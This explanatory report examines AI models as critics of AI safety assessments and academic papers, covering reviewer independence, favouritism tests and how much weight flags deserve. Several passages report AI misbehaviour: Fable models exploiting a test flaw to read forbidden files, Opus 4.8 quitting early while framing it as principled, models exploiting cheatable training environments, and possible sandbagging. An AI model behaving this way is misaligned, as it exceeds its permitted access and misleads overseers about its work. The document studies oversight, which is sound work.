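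The prompt also limits what a favourable review can establish. Anthropic asks the reviewer whether the draft matches what its staff have found and discussed, so the reviewer can approve a draft that faithfully reports a mistaken view. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than the internal evaluations in its alignment assessment, caught several recent incidents, including cases in which Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Before those evaluators reported the incidents, comparing a draft with staff discussions would have given the reviewer little reason to object.

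In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It made that judgement in a different part of the card, and Mythos 5 was not asked in its prompt whether the new estimate was right or whether Anthropic should release the models.

Still, the narrow check is useful because outsiders can rarely do it. Someone who reads only the system card can look for contradictions and weak arguments, but a model with access to staff discussions can check whether staff spent a week worrying about a problem the card never mentions.

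### Why independence is harder here

When a model reviews a paper, the main concern is that the authors or the other reviewers used a similar model and missed the same flaws. When it reviews a safety assessment, it is also related to the model being assessed. The worst case would be a model reviewing the assessment of its own behaviour, because a model with something to hide would be judging whether anyone had found it. Anthropic avoided this in all five cards. But Mythos 5 is the direct predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic trained both to follow the same kind of written principles. If that training causes a fault that the models can't recognise, both may have it.

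An incident in the card for the 5.1 models shows how closely a reviewer can be related to the models under review. An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in a test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, and a further search showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic releases models of this class in two forms with different safeguards. Mythos 5, the reviewer, is the other form of Fable 5, so it was reviewing an account of something its own underlying model had also done. It objected that Anthropic had left out details of two related observations, and it did not try to play the incident down.

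Mythos 5 also did worse on overall misaligned behaviour than the models whose assessments it reviewed, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in Anthropic's own automated audit. Anthropic therefore can't cite a better record as a reason to trust Mythos 5's reviews, though the result doesn't make Mythos 5 a dishonest reviewer.

Claude models also produce much of the evidence that the reviewer reads. In the automated audit, one model, the investigator, invents difficult situations and talks to the model being tested, and another, the judge, scores what happens. Mythos Preview was one of the two investigators for Opus 4.8 and the judge for Sonnet 5. It then reviewed the sections that reported those results. If it had overlooked a type of deception as a judge, it would probably not have noticed as a reviewer that the results left it out.

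*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the evaluators' agreement across the assessment as a whole may reflect shared assumptions, because they come largely from the same family of models. It concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

The reviews are not fully independent of each other either. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to review the Opus 4.8 draft, the model found information about its earlier review for Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic now tells the reviewer to avoid discussion of previous reviews and lists places where it might come across them.

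Tests for favouritism are only partly reassuring. Anthropic checks whether its models give a transcript a better grade when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview's bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade slightly more leniently in this test, which would matter if Anthropic used it for future reviews. But the test measures only favouritism toward Claude. To test for favouritism toward Anthropic, researchers could give the model the same draft and records twice, once under Anthropic's name and once under a competitor's.

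An older model may be less able to find a newer model's faults. Anthropic used older models to check the computer environments in which it trains new ones, and they missed some ways to cheat that the newer models later found. When Anthropic audited all the environments that involve operating a computer through its screen, about half rewarded cheating or made it possible. Using a competitor's model would reduce the loyalty problem, but models from different companies also share many errors.

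### What outside reviewers add

An outside organisation depends on the developer for access, though not on the developer's training. An internal stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). Both could read the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the removals were appropriate. METR could therefore object if Anthropic used the removals to hide something embarrassing.

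Anthropic edited the report in response to both groups. The edits mainly clarified the situation as of summer 2025 and added no new safeguards. METR's review resembled Claude's reviews in that both came after the main work and mostly changed how the company described it.

Outside testers can also produce new evidence, which Claude's reviews are not designed to do. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has separate sections on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. METR tested how far the 5.1 models could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment. A partner discovered the file-reading incident by running its own test.

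Other outsiders have only the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are and does not test the models. A centre like this can criticise a company freely, but it can't check whether the company left out what its staff knew.

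| Reviewer | Sees internal discussions | Can run new tests | Independent of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, for Anthropic's system cards | Most of them | Not part of the task | No |
| METR, for the 2025 risk report | Saw the removed passages | Not part of this review | Separate organisation |
| Partners that test models | Not necessarily | Yes | Separate organisations |
| Simula | No | Not part of the analysis | Yes |

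No common rule seems to require outside evaluators to disclose their own use of models. They have good reasons to use models, since a single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. But if an outside group had Claude read the transcripts and draft the criticism, the group's agreement with Claude's internal review would be much weaker evidence than agreement between a model and people. Outside evaluators could follow Anthropic's practice and publish which model they used, what they gave it and what they asked.

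### A model that tried less hard on safety work

All these reviews depend on the model making a real effort, which recent Claude models have not always done. In its review of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview noted a pattern that staff had discussed a good deal: Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as principled. Evidence from Opus 4.8's internal workings reportedly suggested that it knew it was taking a shortcut. Outside testers who tried Opus 5 before its release told Anthropic that it sometimes investigated too little or left instructions unfinished.

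Low effort is a serious problem for a favourable review, because the value of a model's report that it found nothing important depends on how hard it looked. If the model raises an objection instead, someone can check it however much effort the model made.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a draft hides a serious problem, and that a diligent reviewer would notice it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance of a hidden problem falls to

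(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

Now suppose that the reviewer makes less effort without saying so, and notices the problem only half as often, or 30% of the time. The chance after a clean review would be

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

A review that reports no problems still has some value, but a reader who assumed the model had tried its hardest to find them would be too confident. The published text would look the same whether or not it had.

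The reports about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 concern different models doing other work, so they do not show that Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 neglected their reviews. Stopping early may also be a bad habit rather than an attempt to mislead. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

Developers could test their reviewers for the same fault by planting equally serious errors in a safety assessment and an ordinary product report, then comparing how many the model finds in each. If it found fewer in the safety assessment, they would know to discount safety reviews in which it reports no errors.

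### The case for model critics

The argument for using model critics despite these problems is that checking an objection is often easier than thinking of it. A person may read a long assessment without noticing that two sections contradict each other, but once a model points to both passages, they can confirm the contradiction in a minute without having to trust the model.

An early example is CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had people insert errors into code that ChatGPT had written, and rewarded the critic for finding them. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to a human's 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false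 problems.

CriticGPT is now very old, and it reviewed code, which is easier to check than a claim about a model's honesty. Newer models have helped review material that is less clear-cut. *NEJM AI* had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro review clinical trial manuscripts that several editors already thought likely to be accepted. According to the Alignment journal's organisers, the models found implausible justifications for sample sizes and incomplete descriptions of how trials assigned patients, which some human reviewers had missed. The editors also questioned the models at length about the statistics instead of accepting their first reports.

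The case for model-written review is stronger in safety work because there is so much evidence to read. For Opus 5, Anthropic used models to summarise more than a million training transcripts in stages, while its experts read hundreds themselves. The summaries revealed a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. People could not have read enough transcripts to find out how common this was.

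People still find problems that automated checks miss. During Mythos 5.1's training, manual review showed that some environments were rewarding the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these faults when given much more computing time and better instructions. This suggests that an older model can be a useful critic of a newer one, even if it misses some faults on a quick reading.

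A model may also be able to help settle a dispute that it couldn't have raised itself. The Alignment journal's organisers are interested in a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu in which author and reviewer each try to convince an AI arbitrator. The proposal ranks four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, checking a review, and judging an argument in which both sides have made their case. Allen-Zhu and Xu tested the idea on a real rejection from ICLR 2025 and argue that leading models can already judge such arguments reliably. The organisers think AI arbitration is more promising for disputes about facts than for judgements of a paper's importance.

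When a company drafts a system card, one model could argue that the draft omits a serious concern, the company could reply, and an outside body could judge the exchange. That body would need access to the internal records that both sides cited. So far, companies have shared such records mainly with their own staff, their own models and a few chosen evaluators.

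## How much weight a model's criticism deserves

How much a model's criticism of a paper or safety assessment should count depends mostly on whether anyone can check the criticism and how often the model is wrong. Researchers have proposed everything from ignoring such criticism to letting a model settle disputes between authors and reviewers.

### What a flag is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of the papers submitted to a conference have a fatal error. A model flags 60% of those papers, but also 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, it flags 60 of the 100 flawed ones and 135 of the 900 sound ones. The probability that a flagged paper has a fatal error is

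60 / (60 + 135) ≈ 31%

The flag triples the probability that a paper is flawed, but a flagged paper is still probably sound. A chair who rejected every flagged paper would turn down 135 sound papers to keep out 60 flawed ones.

Now suppose that a second, equally accurate model flags the same paper. If the two models err independently, the second also flags 60% of those 60 flawed papers and 15% of the 135 sound ones. The probability rises to

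36 / (36 + 20.25) = 64%

If the models always err together, the second flags the same 195 papers as the first, and the probability that a flagged paper is flawed stays at 31%. Even if the second model repeats the first one's answer only half the time and otherwise judges independently, a second flag raises the probability to just 38%. So a chair who doesn't know how similar the models' errors are can't tell whether a paper with two flags is probably flawed or probably sound.

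False alarms matter just as much. If the model flagged 5% of sound papers instead of 15%, a single flag would mean a 57% chance that the paper was flawed. AAAI and Google did not count false alarms, so their tests don't show how much weight a flag from either system should get.

### Why checkable criticism needs little trust

These probabilities apply before anyone has examined the criticism. If a model claims that a lemma fails when n = 2, the chair can substitute 2 and check. Once the lemma fails, it no longer matters how accurate the model usually is or how many reviewers consulted it. The same is true of a claim that a paper's code doesn't produce the reported result, because someone can run the code. The model's accuracy only affects how much time people waste on false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking the 195 flags in the example would take about 33 hours and uncover 60 fatal errors.

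Some checks are expensive, and some settle very little. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, combine the two problems in one measure:

effective cost = cost of the check / how decisive it is

A check's effective time is the hours it takes divided by its decisiveness, which is at most 1. A ten-hour proof check that settles the question has an effective time of 10 hours. A two-hour simulation with a decisiveness of 0.1 has an effective time of 20 hours, because its result leaves much doubt.

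No comparable check exists for a verdict that a paper is unoriginal or unimportant. A chair can look up an earlier paper that the model cites, but still has to judge whether the new work adds enough to it. A paper's importance may not be clear for years. The chair therefore has to trust the reviewer's judgement, and needs evidence that the reviewer usually judges originality and importance well.

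That evidence is weak for models. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested an automated judge on AI-written research papers, using criteria that scientists set before they saw the papers. The judge's decisions matched the experts' in all 41 cases on whether a paper had done what the scientists asked. On scientific quality and impact, agreement fell to about 69%, with wide uncertainty.

### When the human is wrong

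A model that contradicts an expert may still be right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that experts had already solved. The team at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly, because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors, which they found when they looked again. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. Researchers who judge model reviewers by their agreement with human reviews could make the same mistake, especially since a typical review is much less reliable than a worked solution.

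*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent model errors into cases where the model was wrong, cases where the grader failed to recognise a correct answer, and cases where the problem or its official solution was faulty. When a model and a reviewer disagree, an area chair could similarly ask whether the model is wrong, someone has misunderstood it, or the reviewer is wrong.

The physics results don't justify deferring to models, though. When Chandra and colleagues turned off web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two problems as impossible. A reviewer who makes that kind of mistake tells authors that a true theorem is false. Weaker models made errors that an expert would have noticed at once. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an expert and a model could have made the same error without anyone noticing. The team could resolve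 the disagreements it did notice because experts could redo the calculations.

### No weight, because judgement must be human

Some critics believe that only people should judge research. *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that researchers who see science as a vocation built on argument, curiosity and care can't delegate judgement to machines. The ecologist Timothée Poisot reached a similar view after receiving a review that still contained a chatbot's remark about the review's "improved clarity and structure". Poisot submits manuscripts to get comments from peers, and said that if the comments don't come from peers, "the entire social contract of peer review is gone", according to DailyAI's *AI stirs up trouble in the science peer review process* (2025).

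The best argument for this position is that a peer has obligations, while a model faces no consequences if its review gets a good paper rejected. Human reviewers submit their own work to the same process, can explain themselves to an editor and may lose their reputation if they are careless.

This is a good reason not to let a model make the decision, but it doesn't justify ignoring an error the model has found. If a model shows that a drug trial counted some patients twice, an editor who publishes the result anyway misleads doctors, just as if a person had found the mistake.

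*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also opposes AI-written reviews, but its objection is to faults in today's systems, such as how much AI reviewers agree with each other. Better models could fix those faults, but that would not resolve Bhardwaj's objection.

### Advice without a vote

AAAI-26 took a middle position by leaving scores out of its AI reviews. SIGOPS, a computer systems group, goes further with a website where three AI personas comment on published papers. One examines a paper's rigour, another its place in the field and the third its possible impact. SIGOPS's *From Theory to Practice* calls these reviews "not verdicts" but "catalysts" for discussion. The conference has already accepted the papers, so the reviews can't affect that decision.

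Supporters of this approach want to use what a model finds and have a responsible person filter out its mistakes. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, doubts that this safeguard is enough. If a tool's developers can't define how its flags should affect a decision, an average reviewer is unlikely to know either. Hullman cites studies in which people relied too heavily on AI advice, especially when they lacked the time, expertise or incentive to check it. Flags also direct attention, so even a reviewer who rejects half of them may overlook a problem the model didn't mention.

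According to the Alignment journal's organisers, some respondents to the AAAI-26 survey feared that an AI review could mislead decision-makers through anchoring or an air of authority, even without a vote. Denying the model a vote limits its formal influence, but the venue still doesn't know how much the model's advice affects decisions.

### Weight only for claims that can be checked

You and colleagues would have models check claims instead of imitating human reviews. Their argument rests on a simple model of how closely a venue's scores track the true value of papers. In it, q is the probability that reviewers verify a paper's claims, and r is the variance of the errors in unverified impressions divided by the variance in papers' true value. The correlation between scores and true value is

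correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

If submissions double and reviewers can't do any more checking, q halves. With r = 1, halving q from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.80.

The formula seems to understate the problem because it treats every score as a blend of verification and impression, whereas the paper initially assumes that reviewers verify some submissions and rely on impressions for the rest. Under that assumption, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlations are 0.82 and 0.76. The recommendation doesn't change. A model raises q by running code or finding real contradictions, not by predicting human scores.

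You et al. also expect that if reviewers rarely verify claims, authors will shift effort from making sure a paper is right to polishing it, because polishing gains them more. This can happen at a prestigious venue long before its reputation suffers.

Other projects have similar aims. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether models can find contradictions in papers, instead of measuring how closely their reviews resemble human ones. The Alignment journal's planned screening tool follows the same principle.

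The easiest faults to check may not be the most important. A venue that gave models weight only on such faults might favour careful but trivial papers over ambitious ones with an unresolved detail. Authors can also satisfy a superficial check without improving their work. You et al. cite an AI assistant for completing the NeurIPS 2024 author checklist, and people could fool that assistant with invented justifications. A model should therefore run the code, for example, and not just confirm that the authors say it is available.

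### Weight equal to a human reviewer's

Few people argue that a model should have exactly the same say as a human reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues come close by suggesting that a model could replace one reviewer in the first stage of grant assessment. *Let papers flow*, a commentary from GRAIL, a company building autonomous science, is enthusiastic about AI review but also describes sending ambiguous or high-stakes cases to humans.

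The case for equal weight is that human reviewers agree so little that a model may not have to be very good to match them. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, has compared human and model ratings of about 33 to 45 papers. The Alignment journal's organisers report that ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were roughly as correlated with human ratings as human ratings were with each other. The results are preliminary, with a wide margin of error. But if they hold up, a venue that averages three noisy human scores would need a good reason to exclude a fourth score that is equally accurate.

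One such reason is that a harsh or generous model could affect every paper at a conference, while a harsh or generous person affects only a few. In Verma's test, even the two strictest of the six models accepted nearly two-thirds of the papers, far more than the real conference did. A venue could adjust for a consistent bias, but would have to do so again with each new version of the model. It also shouldn't give three models three full votes if they tend to make the same mistakes.

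### A model as arbiter

Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) propose a different role for a model, as an arbitrator. Authors and reviewers would argue their cases to the model instead of trying to persuade each other over several rounds.

The strongest argument for this is that the arbitrator only has to follow a debate in which each side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, rather than find the flaws itself. The Alignment journal's organisers add that an arbitrator could save time by asking for details and raising likely counterarguments early.

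They also compare the proposal to a result in theoretical computer science showing that a checker who can question someone claiming to have a proof can verify far more than one who only reads a short written proof. The comparison has limits because the checker in that theorem follows fixed rules and is unaffected by persuasive wording, while a model may be easier to sway. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models raised their scores after confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. An arbitrator with this weakness would favour whichever side sounded more confident. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also warns that model reviewers may perform worse after authors respond, and suggests safeguards such as explicit instructions on calibration.

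Allen-Zhu and Xu's evidence also comes from a single rejected paper. Disputes about importance are especially hard to arbitrate. As the Alignment journal's organisers point out, they often depend on "taste" that experts struggle to put into words, and an arbitrator can't weigh a reason that neither side expresses.

*Traxia* (2026), a design for publishing research by AI agents, reverses these roles. The agent that submits a paper first criticizes its own work, specialist agents review it, and adversarial agents try to refute it. A qualified human researcher then reads the results and publishes a decision with reasons. This leaves a person to judge the questions that are hardest to check, but they would need enough time to question a large amount of machine-written criticism.

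### Testing every judgement before it counts

The positions so far treat models differently from people. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) would instead test any important judgement, from a human or a machine, before it could influence the decision. They argue that reviewers usually can't know whether their judgements are correct. To show this, they sorted ten criteria from 13 sets of review guidelines by how much evidence is available when a venue makes its decision.

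| Evidence available at the time | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Relatively reliable | Complete reporting |
| Limited | Technical correctness, methods, coverage of earlier work, reproducibility, ethics |
| No reliable standard | Novelty, importance, fit with the venue, clarity |

A second evaluator would ask whether the evidence supports each judgement, whether the judgement interprets the paper correctly, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision. The last question is especially useful for model-written reviews, which often list real problems but give them the wrong weight.

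In one version of the scheme, a model writes a criticism without a score, and human supervisors record what they agree with and what the model missed. Separately, human reviewers write criticisms, and a model assigns the score that best fits each one. The chair sees both sets of results. If they conflict and the chair can't resolve the disagreement, the disputed judgement can be given less weight or prevented from deciding the outcome alone.

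The team tried this on one borderline paper, using four original reviews, four human supervisors, an area chair and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two chose to consult the manuscript, and a supervisor can't tell whether a criticism fits a paper without doing so. The area chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder. The trial shows that the procedure is workable, but it doesn't show that it leads to better decisions.

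The scheme also depends on an independent second check, which a venue doesn't get if the reviewer and the supervisor ask the same chatbot.

### AI review as a policy choice

Hullman, who also wrote the blog post signed Jessica, asks what a venue can learn from a successful check. Hullman reviewed 23 papers that connected machine-detectable signals with research quality, and warns that work in this area often does not clearly separate checks of basic integrity from judgements of scientific quality.

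Whether a result replicates is an imperfect guide to whether it is real. A machine learning result can replicate every time because test data leaked into the training data, and a real effect can fail to replicate because the experiment was too small. A model can therefore carry out a check perfectly and still give a chair poor evidence for the conclusion they want to draw, which is a problem for anyone who would give weight to all checkable claims.

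Hullman wants developers to specify what each check is supposed to show, how it should affect the decision, when it fails and how reviewers might misread it. In a demonstration based on psychology studies, statistical significance and an exact replication both helped to identify results with a strong signal relative to noise, but neither helped to show whether an effect's reported direction was right. The same flag could therefore deserve weight for some questions but not others.

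This also explains Hullman's disagreement with *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which argues that venues shouldn't use AI reviews until there is proof that authors can't game them. Hullman thinks no system could meet that standard, so the venue has to decide which side effects it can accept. A venue with a written specification would still have to make that choice and could choose badly, but authors and reviewers would know which assumptions to challenge.

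### What a useful disclosure contains

*AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong about ICML's mass rejections, argues that peer review breaks down when people can no longer trace who made a judgement. A chair would need five pieces of information to weigh a criticism properly, and current rules rarely require all five.

| Information | Why it affects the weight | What current rules ask for |
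|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Versions differ in accuracy and harshness | The tool's name (ICMJE, Elsevier) |
| Prompt | A request for weaknesses will usually produce some | The full exchange (ICLR) |
| Task, comment by comment | The model may have found the problem or only polished the wording | A general purpose (ICMJE, Elsevier) |
| What the reviewer checked, and how | A confirmed error needs little trust in the model | A general statement that the reviewer checked the output (Elsevier) |
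| Whether the authors or other reviewers used the same model | Repeated criticism may add little, and so may a clean report | Nothing |

ICLR comes closest, but reading a long transcript takes time. The Alignment journal's planned tick box is quick to read but contains almost none of this information. The journal's organisers based their tentative policy partly on the Unjournal's, which prefers reviewers to link directly to the model's output. The Unjournal also encourages using models for extensive checks that people couldn't do by hand, but discourages using them for overall ratings.

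A short note could cover the first four items. For example, a reviewer might write, "I gave the paper to [model and version] and asked it to check the proofs. My second objection came from the model, and I confirmed it by substituting n = 2. I wrote the other objections before using the model." With automatic logs like those in the NeurIPS experiment, reviewers don't have to describe the prompt, but the logs can't record what a reviewer checked on paper or asked another chatbot.

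The reviewer can't supply the fifth item alone, because they don't know which models the authors or other reviewers used. The venue would have to collect the model names from everyone and compare them. It could then tell the chair that, for example, the authors and two of the three reviewers had used the same model, without identifying the reviewers.

Reviewers could still lie about what they checked, but a specific account is easier to test than a general assurance. If a reviewer says they confirmed an objection by substituting n = 2, the chair can repeat the calculation, but the chair can't check a bare claim that they carefully reviewed the model's output.
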